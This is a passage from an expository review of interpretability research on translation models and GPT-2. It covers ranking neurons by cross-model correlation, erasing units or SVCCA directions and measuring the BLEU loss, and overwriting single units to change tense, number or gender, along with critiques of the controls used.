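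The third ranking, LinReg, allows for a counterpart that is spread over many units. It predicts the unit's activation at each word $t$ from all 500 units of another model, by linear regression, and ranks units by the mean squared error:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( x_i^m(t) - w \cdot x^{m'}(t) - b \right)^2$$

The weights $w$ and the constant $b$ minimize the error, and units are ranked from lowest error to highest. Because the error depends on scale, a unit whose activation hardly varies has a small error whatever it responds to, unless the researcher first rescales all units to the same variance.

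A fourth method, SVCCA, ranks directions rather than single units.

### The damage from erasing them

To test the rankings, Bau and colleagues zeroed units in the finished encoder states at every source word, starting from the top or bottom of a ranking and erasing progressively more units. In an English-Spanish model, erasing the top 50 units, a tenth of the layer, lowered BLEU by 15 to 20 points, while erasing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 to 3. The pattern was similar for MaxCorr, MinCorr and LinReg. It also held for French and Chinese with MaxCorr, and Bau and colleagues report similar trends for the other language pairs and rankings.

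Erasing an encoder unit can remove information about the word being translated, and it can also shift attention to the wrong word, because the attention weights depend on the encoder's states too. The BLEU losses don't separate these two effects.

The experiment compared only the two ends of each ranking. The gap between them shows that the rankings are informative, but a random set of 50 units would have been a useful third case. If perturbing that set lowered the score by about 3 points, the top units would be exceptional and the bottom ones ordinary. If it lowered the score by 15, the opposite would be true.

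The method does not need separately trained models. Bau and colleagues computed MaxCorr between the final version of a model and earlier checkpoints of the same model. The top 50 units in the new ranking included 34 of the original top 50 for English-Spanish and 33 for English-Arabic. Two random sets of 50 from a layer of 500 would share about five. Erasing the top units in the new ranking again harmed translation more than erasing the bottom ones. The units that recur across models are therefore largely the ones that stay stable late in training, and it's hard to tell which property has more to do with their importance.

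### What the top units respond to

To find out what a unit responds to, they calculated how much of the variation in its activation disappears once the word's position in the sentence is known:

$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{E[\text{Var}(x \mid \text{position})]}{\text{Var}(x)}$$

They did the same for the identity of the word, and looked at plots of the activations. The top ten units by MaxCorr in one English-Spanish model were:

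| Rank | Unit | Explained by position | Explained by word | Responds to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 464 | 92% | 10% | Position |
| 2 | 342 | 88% | 7.9% | Position |
| 3 | 260 | 0.71% | 94% | Conjunctions such as "and" and "or" |
| 4 | 49 | 11% | 6.1% | The several words after "and" or "or" |
| 5 | 124 | 77% | 48% | Position |
| 6 | 394 | 0.38% | 22% | Noun phrases |
| 7 | 228 | 0.38% | 96% | Unclear ("the", "this", "on", "that") |
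| 8 | 133 | 0.14% | 87% | Adjectives |
| 9 | 221 | 1% | 30% | Noun phrases |
| 10 | 90 | 0.49% | 28% | Beginnings of noun phrases |

The percentages for position and word identity can add up to more than 100, as they do for unit 124, because some words tend to occur at particular positions. Both can also be small, as they are for unit 49, whose activation depends on whether a conjunction came shortly before.

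The next ten units include some for plural nouns, dates and text inside parentheses. One unit is strongly positive for "islands", "activities" and "measures", whose usual Spanish translations are feminine, and strongly negative for "states", "principles" and "aspects", whose translations are masculine. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so the encoder must have learned this grouping from the Spanish side of the training data. Bau and colleagues could not say what three of the top 20 units do.

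The other two rankings favour different units. MinCorr's top 20 contains 13 position units, compared with four for MaxCorr and seven for LinReg. Every model, including the copiers, must track each word's position in the sentence, so it makes sense that position units have good matches in all of them. The activations of the other 13 units in LinReg's top 20 depend mostly on the word itself. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that models often spread information about the current word over several units, which a regression can combine, unlike a one-to-one match.

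**Parentheses.** In each of the 15 translation models, the unit that best predicts whether a word is inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets was identified by its F1 score. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a unit finds most of the words inside and raises few false alarms. The best units scored between 0.35 and 0.81, and in most models the second-best unit scored much lower. The best unit is in the top 50 by MaxCorr in 13 models, but in the top 50 by MinCorr in only seven.

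**Noun phrases.** The search was repeated for units that predict whether a word begins, continues or lies outside a noun phrase. The best unit in each model was right for 64% to 78% of words. That unit ranks in the top 50 in 12 models by MaxCorr, but in three by MinCorr and two by LinReg. Erasing the top 50 units does about the same damage under all three rankings, even though these grammatical units are harder to find with MinCorr and LinReg.

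That might be because the rankings overlap. Seven units are in the top 20 of all three, four for position and three for conjunctions or punctuation. Erasing these seven could cause most of the damage, whichever ranking supplies the other 43. Alternatively, quite different sets of 50 units could be about equally important. Erasing only the seven would help decide between these explanations.

### Why the curves don't give one unit's effect

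An erasure curve shows the loss $L(k)$ after erasing the top $k$ units. The difference $L(10) - L(9)$ is the effect of erasing the tenth unit from a model that has already lost nine others. This can be very different from the effect of erasing only that unit from an intact model.

Suppose that two units together are worth 10 BLEU points, and that a researcher erases them one after the other.

| | Loss from erasing only the first | Loss from erasing only the second | Loss from erasing both | Drop on the curve at the second |
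|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit is enough | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Both units are necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If either of two units is enough to maintain translation quality, erasing only one has no effect, and the whole loss appears on the curve when the researcher erases the second. If both are necessary, the whole loss appears when the researcher erases the first. Swapping the two units in the ranking would move the loss to the other unit, even though the model has not changed.

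The first case is a realistic concern here because 13 of MinCorr's top 20 units track position, so the decoder may well work without any one of them. If so, the curve would fall steeply only once few position units were left, and the units removed at that point would look more important than the rest.

If erasing 50 units lowers the score by 15 to 20 points, the mean drop is 0.3 to 0.4 points per unit, and at least one unit must cause a drop at least that large when it is erased after the units ranked above it. But we can't tell from the total whether five units account for nearly all of the loss or all 50 contribute a little. Measuring each unit's own effect would require erasing it alone, and Bau and colleagues report no such test. They show that the top 50 units matter together, but not that unit 464, which ranks first by MaxCorr, matters more than unit 90.

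The ranking orders units by their correlation with other models, not by their effect on translation, and erasure then checks that order in bulk. A unit that is vital to one model but has no counterpart in others would rank near the bottom. Erasing the bottom 50 units causes only a modest loss, so it is unlikely that many of them are vital, but this result does not cover the 400 units in the middle of the ranking.

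### Do other rankings find equally important units?

The results would mean less if any sensible ranking produced the same gap. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2019) compared several rankings in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, which has the same six authors as the study by Bau and colleagues. They translated English into French, French into English and German into English with two-layer bidirectional LSTMs. For each language pair, they split the data into three parts and trained one model on each.

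Their main ranking is close to MaxCorr. Each unit's score is its highest correlation with any unit in the other two models for the same language pair:

$$\text{score}(M_{ij}) = \max_{i' \neq i,\; j'} \rho(M_{ij}, M_{i'j'})$$

$M_{ij}$ is unit $j$ of model $i$. The printed formula has no absolute value, so it would not detect a perfect counterpart with the opposite sign. If signs are random and a unit has one counterpart in each of the two other models, both counterparts would have the opposite sign in a quarter of cases.

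| | Units to choose from | Share erased | Loss, top 50 | Loss, bottom 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, English-Spanish | 500 | 10% | 15–20 BLEU | 2–3 BLEU |
| Dalvi and colleagues, three language pairs | 2,000 | 2.5% | 15–20 BLEU | 0.5 BLEU |

The total of 2,000 units follows from Dalvi and colleagues' statement that 50 units are 2.5% of the total, and it matches two layers with 500 units in each reading direction. Erasing 50 of 2,000 units did the same damage as erasing 50 of 500, a share four times as large. The smaller loss from erasing the least important units is less surprising, because the least important 50 of 2,000 are a more extreme selection than the least important 50 of 500. The models, training data and language pairs also differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

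Dalvi and colleagues tested whether the units that recur across models are just the ones with the most variable activations. Zeroing such units would change the hidden state most, and a researcher could find them without training extra models. They ranked the units of a single model by variance, and separately by distance from the mean. The top 50 units of these rankings had less than 10% in common with the top 50 of the cross-model ranking. Erasing units in the new orders, from either the high end or the low end, also did less damage than following the cross-model ranking. This is good evidence that agreement between models captures something that the size of the activations does not.

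**Rankings from a grammatical label.** They also trained a classifier to predict part of speech from all the activations, and ranked units by the size of their weights in the classifier. The ranking worked well for the classifier. The classifier labelled 93.5% of English words correctly with all units, 69.8% with only the top 10% and the rest set to zero, and 15.8% with only the bottom 10%.

In the English-French model, erasing the units that predict part of speech in order did less harm than erasing the most shared units first, but more than erasing the least shared units first. Erasing units that predict semantic labels, such as whether a word names a location, had a similar effect but did slightly more damage.

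These units may encode part of speech without the decoder relying on them. Or the decoder may use them fully but need much more than part of speech. Perturbing only units chosen for one property leaves those for position, punctuation and everything else unchanged, whereas the cross-model ranking can include units of all these kinds. A BLEU score can't distinguish between these explanations.

Dalvi and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a word was near the beginning, middle or end of its sentence. Its top units were the same position units that headed the cross-model ranking. Other units high in that ranking responded to conjunctions, determiners and punctuation, much as in the English-Spanish model above.

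One of their position units also shows a weakness of erasing units by setting them to zero. Its activation is strongly negative at the start of a sentence, close to zero in the middle and strongly positive at the end, so zeroing it gives every word the activation of a mid-sentence word. Li and Janson call this spoofing. Several position units are at the top of each ranking, so some of the 15 to 20 points may come from giving the decoder misleading positions, and not only from removing position information.

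### Recurring units in language models

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) later tested the idea on GPT-2, a Transformer that continues English text rather than translating it. They mention Bau and colleagues among their inspirations, and compared five versions of the model that differ only in their random starting weights.

They added a control that the translation studies lack. With thousands of candidates, a unit may have a fairly good match even if single units have no special role in the network. So they also found each unit's best match in a scrambled copy of the other model's layers, where every coordinate is a random mixture of a layer's units. They subtracted the correlation with this scrambled match from the correlation with the best real match, and called a unit universal if the difference, averaged over the other models, exceeded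 0.5.

In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of the 98,304 units passed, about 1.3%. In the small version, 4.16% did. The threshold is arbitrary, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but most units clearly have no close counterpart. A unit's best match in the most similar model and its best match in the least similar one differed by only 0.049 on average, so MaxCorr and MinCorr would give nearly the same scores here. The English-Arabic tense unit's scores were much further apart, at 0.69 and 0.03, probably because the five GPT-2 models do the same task on the same data, whereas the 18 translation models produce text in six different languages.

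In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) zeroed all the universal units in small GPT-2 models, about 5% of the total. This changed the predicted next-word probabilities substantially, while zeroing non-universal units changed them very little. Most of the effect came from units in the first layer.

The direction of the result agrees with the translation experiments, but the comparison is hard to interpret. The paper describes the control as zeroing "all non-universal neurons". Taken literally, that means zeroing about 95% of the units in the feed-forward layers had minimal effect, which is hard to believe. If the control group was smaller, the comparison depends heavily on its size. Like the translation studies, this one erased whole groups of units, so it doesn't measure the effect of any single unit.

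Not every ranking separates important units from unimportant ones. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021) reports that, in experiments on properties such as Spanish gender, zeroing about 400 units in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, usually left a language model's error rate unchanged. The choice of ranking made little difference. Part of the reason may be that each ranking, like the part-of-speech list of Dalvi and colleagues, was for a single property. The result doesn't contradict the large BLEU losses in recurrent translation models, because the models and the measure of damage were also different.

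## Can changing one unit change the tense, number or gender of a translation?

BLEU losses show that a group of units matters to translation, but not what any single unit contributes. In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues overwrote one unit, or at most a few, at chosen words and checked whether the translation changed in a specific way, such as from past to present tense. This is the closest published case of perturbing a single unit in a translation model.

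In September 2018, Google Translate turned a Turkish sentence about a doctor into "he is a doctor" and one about a nurse into "she is a nurse", although the Turkish pronoun "o" can refer to a man or a woman. The researchers thought that a user who knows the right gender from another source might get the model to produce it by changing the right unit.

### The procedure

The success rates come from one of the English-Spanish LSTMs. Suppose the aim is to move the translation of "supported" from the past tense to the present. The procedure has five steps:

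1. Label the words of a development set for tense with software, in both the English sentences and their Spanish reference translations. "Supported" and "apoyó" are both past.
2. Link each English word to the Spanish word that translates it, with an alignment program trained on 2 million sentences of United Nations text. The program links "supported" to "apoyó".
3. For every encoder unit, predict the tense of the Spanish word from the unit's activation at the English word. The classifier fits one bell curve to the activations for past and another to those for present, and picks the more likely tense. Rank the units by how well this works.
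4. Overwrite the top unit, or the top few, at each English word that has the property, and let the decoder translate.
5. Label and align the new translation. The trial is a success if the English word is now linked to a Spanish word in the present tense.

Step 3 predicts a property of the Spanish word because English doesn't always have it. For example, the English word "parties" has no gender, but the model translates it as "partes", which is feminine.

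The replacement value in step 4 is the shifted value introduced earlier:

$$\alpha = \mu_1 + \beta(\mu_1 - \mu_2)$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the unit's mean for the old property and $\mu_2$ its mean for the wanted one, so $\beta = -1$ gives the wanted mean. A positive $\beta$ pushes the unit further from the wanted mean. Bau and colleagues may have meant to define the two means the other way round, in which case positive values would overshoot the wanted mean. Either definition can produce the same replacement values.

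Every past-tense verb gets the same replacement value, whatever its original activation was.

### Results for tense

For tense, overwriting only the single most predictive unit was enough to produce these outcomes:

| Attempted change | Words | Wanted tense | Old tense | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 1,225 | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
| Present to past | 3,235 | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

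The translation kept only the old tense in 7% or 8% of cases. Changing past to present succeeded in 67% of cases and present to past in 49%, and the last column accounts for almost all of that difference. Among words whose translation had exactly one of the two tenses, 91% had the intended tense for past to present and 86% for present to past. Changing the unit therefore removes the old tense about equally well in both directions, but the decoder less often replaces it with a past-tense verb than with a present-tense one.

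"Neither" means that the software did not link the English word to any Spanish word in the past or present tense. Bau and colleagues call this a partial success because the original tense is gone. That seems fair if "supported" became the infinitive "apoyar" or the noun "apoyo". But "neither" would also include verbs that the decoder dropped, nonsense words, and ordinary verbs that the software mislabelled or misaligned. The counts also cover only the modified translations, so we can't tell how many of these words would have had no tensed counterpart without the change.

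At the setting with the highest success rate, BLEU fell by about 2 points. Part of this loss comes from the intended change, because the reference translation keeps the original tense. Unintended damage therefore probably accounts for less than the full 2 points.

Bau and colleagues appear to have chosen the units, picked the best replacement value and counted the successes on the same development set, which would make the success rates slightly too high. The bias is unlikely to be large, because there were more than a thousand words in each direction and only one number to tune.

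### Results for number and gender

Number and gender were harder to change than tense. The best success rates, 37% for number and 21% for gender, required overwriting the top five units rather than one. Overwriting more than five did not help. Bau and colleagues suspect that these two properties are spread across more units than tense is.

Spanish grammar may explain part of the low rate for gender. A Spanish verb has a form for each tense, so the decoder can change "apoyó" to "apoya" and keep the meaning. Most nouns have only one gender, so to make the translation of "parties" masculine, the decoder has to find a different noun, and there may not be a good one. Articles and adjectives have masculine and feminine forms, but they must agree with the noun. For these reasons, even if a single unit encoded gender perfectly, overwriting it would often fail to change the gender of the translation.

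Number doesn't have this problem, since nearly every Spanish noun has a singular and a plural. However, the rest of the sentence can make number harder to change. If the subject becomes singular, the verb must too, but the encoder's state at the verb still reflects a plural subject.

### "The interested parties"

In one example, Bau and colleagues gave a unit increasingly large replacement values only at the word "parties" in the phrase "The interested parties". The unit is negative at plural nouns and positive at singular ones.

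| Replacement value | Spanish output | Literal meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | abiertas particulares | open particular | plural |
| −0.5 | Observaciones interesadas | interested observations | plural |
| −0.25, −0.125 or 0 | Las partes interesadas | the interested parties | plural |
| 0.125 | La parte interesada | the interested party | singular |
| 0.25 | Cuestion interesada | interested question | singular |
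| 0.5 or 1 | Gran útil | great useful | singular |

At 0.125 the whole phrase changes correctly. The article goes from "las" to "la" and the adjective from "interesadas" to "interesada", although the encoder states at "The" and "interested" are unchanged. Bau and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which has learned what well-formed Spanish looks like. After "La parte", a singular adjective is by far the most likely continuation. This doesn't fully explain the article, because "La" comes before "parte". The decoder must have used the changed state at "parties" to produce the article, unless it was comparing several complete translations at once.

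The useful range of values is narrow. Of the values shown, only 0.125 gives a correct singular. At 0.25 the noun is wrong, and at 0.5 and above there is no noun. These last outputs still have the right number, so they could count as successes in step 5, which doesn't check the meaning.

Scoring only the wanted property can miss other changes to the sentence. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) pushed language models toward a chosen tense by shifting their activations along a direction. When one model had to repeat "He has thought about this", it produced "He had not thought about anything else", which has the intended tense but a different meaning.

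The gender examples use a unit that is negative for masculine nouns and positive for feminine ones. Setting it to 0 or 0.25 gives the usual feminine translation of "The interested parties". Setting it to −0.25 or −0.5 gives "Los partidos interados". "Partidos" is masculine but normally means political parties, and "interados" is not a standard Spanish word. "Questions relating to information" has a better masculine alternative. At −1, the feminine "Cuestiones relativas a la información" becomes "Temas relativos a la información", which means nearly the same, and the adjective agrees with the new noun. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that they picked all these examples because they worked well.

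### Tense in five languages

They also changed the tense of the translation of "The committee supported the efforts of the authorities" in all five target languages, using the English-Arabic model's tense unit, unit 8, and its closest counterparts in the other models. Unit 8 is positive at "recognizes" and "recalls" and negative at "published" and "held". The past tense "held" has no "-ed" ending, so the unit responds to more than spelling. Some of its mistakes do seem to come from spelling, though, such as a weak positive activation at the plural noun "videos".

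The values needed to produce the present tense differ widely. In Russian, −1 was enough, while the Arabic example used 10 and the French one −20. In Arabic, the intervention also changed the phrasing from "the efforts of the authorities" to "the efforts that the authorities invest".

In Spanish, setting the unit to 0 gave the present "apoya", and setting it to −3 gave the imperfect "apoyaba", a past tense for ongoing or habitual actions. An LSTM unit's original activation lies between −1 and 1, so −3 is lower than both the original value and 0. The printed values therefore put the imperfect at one end of the range, although Bau and colleagues describe a transition from past to imperfect to present, which suggests it would fall in the middle.

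The largest value was −50, for Chinese. The ordinary translation, 委员会支持当局的努力, doesn't specify when the action happens. With the unit at −50, the decoder added 正在 before the verb. Chinese has no present-tense form, and 正在, which marks an action in progress, is the nearest equivalent. The sentence now means that the committee "is supporting" the efforts.

Bau and colleagues say that the large value is consistent with the lack of tense marking in Chinese. If the decoder seldom uses tense, training may have given this unit very small weights, so that only a huge activation would affect the output. But −50 is far outside the range the decoder received in training. A state with 500 coordinates between −1 and 1 can't be longer than √500, or about 22.4, and one coordinate at −50 is more than twice that length. The example shows that the decoder can turn an extreme value of this unit into a sensible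 marker of time, but it is much weaker evidence that the unit influences Chinese translations at its normal values.

### Are the most predictive units the ones the model uses?

Bau and colleagues chose units for how well they predict a property, but a unit can be predictive without affecting the output. The successes still hold, because if overwriting a unit changes a translation from past to present tense, the decoder responds to that unit, however the researchers found it. The failures are harder to interpret, since a success rate of 21% for gender could mean either that no small set of units controls gender or that the five chosen units were the wrong ones.

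In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov tested how much the two kinds of unit overlap. They used M-BERT and XLM-R, multilingual Transformers trained to fill in missing words. These models don't translate, but they output a word at every position. Given a complete sentence, they should reproduce it, so any change in a word after an intervention is easy to see. Antverg and Belinkov changed units at all words with a given property, in layer 2, 7 or 12, each of which has 768 units.

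They compared three ways of ranking the units:

- **Bell curves.** This method fits bell curves to the activations, as Bau and colleagues did, but builds up a set by repeatedly adding the unit that most improves the prediction.
- **Classifier weights.** This is close to the ranking by Dalvi and colleagues, and puts the units with the largest weights in a linear classifier first.
- **Difference in means.** This method needs no classifier. It ranks units by the gap between their mean activations for the two values of the property, such as masculine and feminine.

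The bell-curve ranking was the best of the three at finding small sets of units that predict a property. To test which units the model uses, Antverg and Belinkov pushed the top-ranked units toward the property's other value and counted the words that changed only in the intended way. Changing "makes" to "made" counts as a correct change of tense, but changing it to "prepared" does not. The table gives the results for layer 2 of M-BERT at the point where changing more units helped little, with the number of changed units in brackets.

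| Property | Bell curves | Classifier weights | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 26% (150) | 39% (60) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish tense | 15% (140) | 20% (110) | 27% (60) |
| Spanish number | 19% (100) | 28% (110) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 25% (80) | 29% (50) | 37% (50) |

The ranking that worked best for prediction worked worst for changing the output. In XLM-R, the bell-curve ranking also did worse than the other two, neither of which was clearly better than the other. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses but is not identical to it.

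This matters for the translation experiment because its selection step also relies on bell curves. A different ranking might have raised the success rates for number and gender. The order of difficulty also differed between the studies. In the table, gender and number are easier to change than tense in Spanish, whereas tense was by far the easiest to change in the LSTM. The models and measures differ, but gender doesn't seem to always be harder to control.

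The comparison of rankings is flawed, however, because the size of each push was proportional to the difference between the unit's two means. The third ranking puts the units with the largest differences first, so its units received the largest pushes. Some of its advantage may come from these larger pushes rather than from finding units that the model uses more. A fairer test would give each ranking pushes of the same total size.

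Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) noticed a similar gap in language models that translate. They report in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* that some directions that strongly affected a classifier's prediction had no similar effect on the text the model produced. They describe this as an anecdotal observation.

### Zeroing a unit or pushing it toward another value

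Antverg and Belinkov also compared their pushes with zeroing. For each selected unit $i$, the push was

$$h_i \rightarrow h_i + a_i(\mu_2 - \mu_1)$$

where $\mu_1$ is the unit's mean for the present value of the property and $\mu_2$ its mean for the wanted one. The strength $a_i$ was 8 for the top-ranked unit and fell to 0 for the lowest. Bau and colleagues replaced the activation altogether, whereas here the push is added to it, so differences between words survive.

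They applied both interventions to the same 50 units for Spanish gender in layer 2, chosen by the difference in means:

| Intervention | Words the model got wrong | Words that changed only in gender |
|---|---|---|
| Push toward the other gender | 49% | 37% |
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |

Zeroing these units had almost no effect. Even when Antverg and Belinkov zeroed 600 to 700 of the 768 units, the errors were mostly meaningless punctuation rather than words with a different gender or tense. Zeroing the lowest-ranked units first sometimes worked better than zeroing the highest-ranked first.

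When the model translated "The interested parties" into Spanish, setting the number unit to zero at "parties" left the translation, "Las partes interesadas", unchanged, but setting it to 0.125 produced a correct singular. A researcher who only zeroed the unit at that word would have missed its influence on number.

The size of the change also contributes to the contrast. At a strength of 8, the top unit moves eight times the distance between its two means, while zeroing moves it only by the size of its activation. Antverg and Belinkov tried strengths from 1 to 12. Low strengths changed few words correctly, and high strengths changed more but also caused more unrelated errors. So the experiment doesn't show that a push works better than zeroing when both move the units equally far.

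### What a random unit would add

Bau and colleagues didn't report the effect of changing a randomly chosen unit in the same way. Setting any unit to −20 might disrupt the decoder enough that it loses a verb's tense and defaults to the more common one. In their counts, present-tense words outnumber past-tense words by 3,235 to 1,225. This could explain some of the 67% of verbs that changed from past to present.

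The 49% that changed from present to past are harder to explain this way, because the past is the less common tense. This lower figure is therefore better evidence that the unit affects tense specifically.

Antverg and Belinkov included random rankings. Pushing random units sometimes raised the error rate a little, and pushing the lowest-ranked units had no effect on the output. But most random units have similar means for both values of a property, so they received small pushes. A stricter control for the translation experiment would set a random unit to the same value at the same verbs and count the four outcomes again. If about 67% of past-tense verbs still became present, the chosen unit would have no special connection to tense. If nearly all stayed in the past, the size of the change could not explain the result.

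Comparing the chosen unit with a random one wouldn't show whether the chosen unit also affects other properties. To test this for directions, Brinkmann and colleagues translated each sentence with and without a change to one direction, and used classifiers to look for unintended changes in tense, number or gender, which were rare. Bau and colleagues don't report how often their units cause unintended changes, so a unit that changes tense in 67% of cases might also change the number of some verbs.

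## How does removing a direction compare with removing a unit?

If a property lies along a direction that mixes many units, changing one unit tests only a small part of it. Researchers can instead remove the whole direction, as Bau and colleagues did in the English-Spanish model whose units they had erased. Removing five directions lowered BLEU about as much as zeroing 50 units. The two kinds of removal may not change the hidden state by the same amount, so this result doesn't show that directions matter ten times as much as units.

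### The algebra

To remove a direction $v$ from a state $h$, a researcher takes the activation along it, $v \cdot h$, and subtracts that much of $v$:

$$h \rightarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

The new state has zero activation along $v$ and the same activation as before along every direction perpendicular to $v$. Its distance from the old state is $|v \cdot h|$. If $v$ is the axis of unit $i$, then $v \cdot h$ is $h_i$, and the formula sets that unit to zero.

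Suppose a layer has two units with the state $h = (3, 3)$, and the rest of the network outputs their sum, $h_1 + h_2 = 6$.

| Removed | New state | Distance moved | Loss in output | Loss per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | (0, 3) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | 4.24 | 6 | 1.41 |
| Direction (1, −1)/√2 | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | – |

Removing the direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the output twice as much as zeroing a unit does, partly because it moves the state further. Relative to the distance moved, its effect is still 1.41 times as large, because the output changes fastest along this direction.

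Removing the direction (1, −1)/√2 does nothing here because the state has no activation along it. Even if the state had some, removing it would not change the output, which does not depend on this direction. For example, the state (5, 1) also gives an output of 6, and removing (1, −1)/√2 moves it by 2.83 to (3, 3), where the output is still 6. A perturbation can thus move a state a long way without changing the output.

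For any output of the form $g \cdot h$, where $g$ is a list of fixed weights, the loss is

$$(v \cdot h)(g \cdot v)$$

The effect of removing a direction $v$ depends on how far the state extends along $v$ and how strongly the output depends on $v$. Since units are themselves directions, moving the state along the most influential direction affects the output at least as much as changing the most influential unit by the same amount. The two effects are equal if the output depends on only one unit, and the direction's effect is √500, or about 22.4, times as large if the output depends equally on 500 units. It is therefore unsurprising when a well-chosen direction has a larger effect than a well-chosen unit, and only the size of the difference is informative.

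Suppose a researcher removes each direction in a full set of perpendicular directions, one at a time, and adds up the losses. The total is also the same for every such set, and the choice of set affects only how evenly it is split among the directions. In the example, the losses are 3 and 3 for the two units, and 6 and 0 for the two mixed directions. The totals match exactly only for outputs of the form $g \cdot h$, so for a real translation model this is a rough guide.

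### How SVCCA chooses directions

A layer of 500 units has infinitely many directions, so a researcher needs some way to pick them. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, proposed comparing two trained networks and looking for directions that they share. For two translation models that read the same English text, the method works like this:

1. For each model, make a table of activations with one row per word and one column per unit.
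2. In each table, find the direction along which the activations vary most, then the one that varies most among those perpendicular to it, and so on. Keep enough directions to account for 99% of the variance and discard the rest.
3. Using only what is left, find one direction in each model such that the activations along the two directions correlate as highly as possible. Then find the next-best pair, whose activations must be uncorrelated with those of the first pair, and continue in the same way.
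4. Rank the pairs by their correlation.

The method is named after steps 2 and 3, which are a singular value decomposition and a canonical correlation analysis. Step 3 wouldn't be reliable alone because correlation ignores scale, so a direction along which a model's activations barely vary could top the ranking. Raghu and colleagues found that many such directions are mostly noise.

The method can find matches that a comparison of units misses. Suppose, for example, that tense $T$ and number $N$ vary independently and by the same amount. One model has a unit for each, and the other has two units with activations $T + N$ and $T - N$. Every unit's MaxCorr score, its best correlation with a unit in the other model, is then only 0.71. But in the second model, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has the activation √2 × $T$, which correlates perfectly with the first model's tense unit.

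SVCCA would find two pairs of directions with a correlation of 1 here. These pairs need not correspond to tense and number, because any mixture of the two also matches perfectly. The method finds the information that two models share, but the individual directions need not match any recognized linguistic property.

Raghu and colleagues tested the directions on networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They trained two networks from different random starting weights, compared a layer of 512 units, and kept only that layer's top 25 directions. The network classified images nearly as accurately as before, without retraining. When they kept single units instead, chosen at random or for their high activations, they needed far more than 25 to match that accuracy.

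They then checked how many units these directions involve. After restricting the layer to the top 20 directions, they also restricted it to the 100 units most important to those directions, and accuracy fell. From this they inferred that each direction is spread over at least five units on average. Neither way of choosing single units involved comparing networks, though, so some of the directions' advantage may come from better selection.

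### Five directions or fifty units

Bau and colleagues ran SVCCA on pairs of their translation models and erased directions from the top or bottom of the ranking. To erase several directions at once, they used a projection:

$$E' = E\,C\,(C^T C)^{-1} C^T$$

$E$ is the table of activations, and $C$ has one column for each kept direction. The formula replaces each hidden state $h$ with the nearest combination of the kept directions. If all the directions are perpendicular and together cover the whole layer, leaving out the column for $v$ gives the same result as $h - (v \cdot h)v$.

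But the directions found by canonical correlation analysis needn't be perpendicular, even though the activations along them are uncorrelated. Suppose the two directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and a researcher erases the first by projecting onto the second. The projection moves (3, 3) to (2.52, 3.36). The activation along the first direction drops only from 3 to 2.52, because projection removes only what the kept directions can't reproduce. Direct removal would have made it zero. Bau and colleagues don't report how far their directions were from perpendicular, so it's hard to know how much this affected the result.

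Erasing the top five directions, 1% of the total, lowered BLEU by 15 points, an average of 3 points each. Erasing the top 50 units had lowered it by 15 to 20 points, an average of 0.3 to 0.4 each. With 50 directions erased, the model translated poorly.

The top directions also respond to different things from the top units. Position in the sentence explains 86% of the variation along the first SVCCA direction. Word identity explains more than half of the variation, and up to 90%, along the other nine directions in the top ten. MinCorr's top units mostly track position, and Bau and colleagues think a few units are enough to do that.

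This difference may explain some of the gap. SVCCA requires the activations along its directions to be uncorrelated, so once one direction tracks position, no later direction can be a near-copy of it. In a ranking of units, many position units can come before any other kind. Five directions can therefore cover five kinds of information, while some of the 50 units may duplicate one another. The difference also means that the two 15-point losses may reflect different kinds of damage. Losing word identity might produce fluent sentences about the wrong things, and losing position might produce the right words in the wrong order, but BLEU doesn't measure which kind occurred.

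### What would make the comparison fair?

Erasing five directions removes far fewer numbers per word than erasing 50 units, so by that measure the result clearly favours directions. The two erasures could be matched in several other respects, but the experiment matches them in few of these.

LSTM activations lie between −1 and 1, so zeroing 50 units can move a hidden state by at most √50, or about 7.1. A direction with equal weight on all 500 units can have an activation of up to √500, or about 22.4, so removing it could move the state by about three times that maximum. The actual distances were surely smaller than these limits, but Bau and colleagues don't report them.

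Suppose two units each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The direction (1, 1)/√2 has a variance of 1.8, and (1, −1)/√2 has a variance of 0.2. Zeroing one unit removes half of the total variance, while removing the first direction removes 90% of it.

Two removals that eliminate the same amount of variance can move the hidden states by different distances. If the activation along a direction is 3 at every word, removing the direction moves every state by 3 but destroys no information about which word is which. Replacing the activation with its mean instead of zero would avoid this shift. SVCCA ranks directions by correlation rather than variance, so the top five could account for a large or modest share of the variance.

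The translation study comes closest to selecting units and directions fairly, because it ranks both by agreement between separately trained models and uses BLEU for neither. However, SVCCA can adjust hundreds of weights for each direction to increase that agreement, while MaxCorr can only choose among 500 fixed units.

A baseline of random directions should remove as much variance as the SVCCA directions do. In a layer of 500 units, five random perpendicular directions contain on average 1% of a state's squared length, so erasing them would probably do little harm. A 15-point loss from erasing five SVCCA directions might then look large only because the random directions barely changed the state. Bau and colleagues used the bottom of the SVCCA ranking as their comparison, and erasing from there did much less damage. This shows that the ranking is informative, but not that erasing its top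 directions does more damage than erasing others with the same variance.

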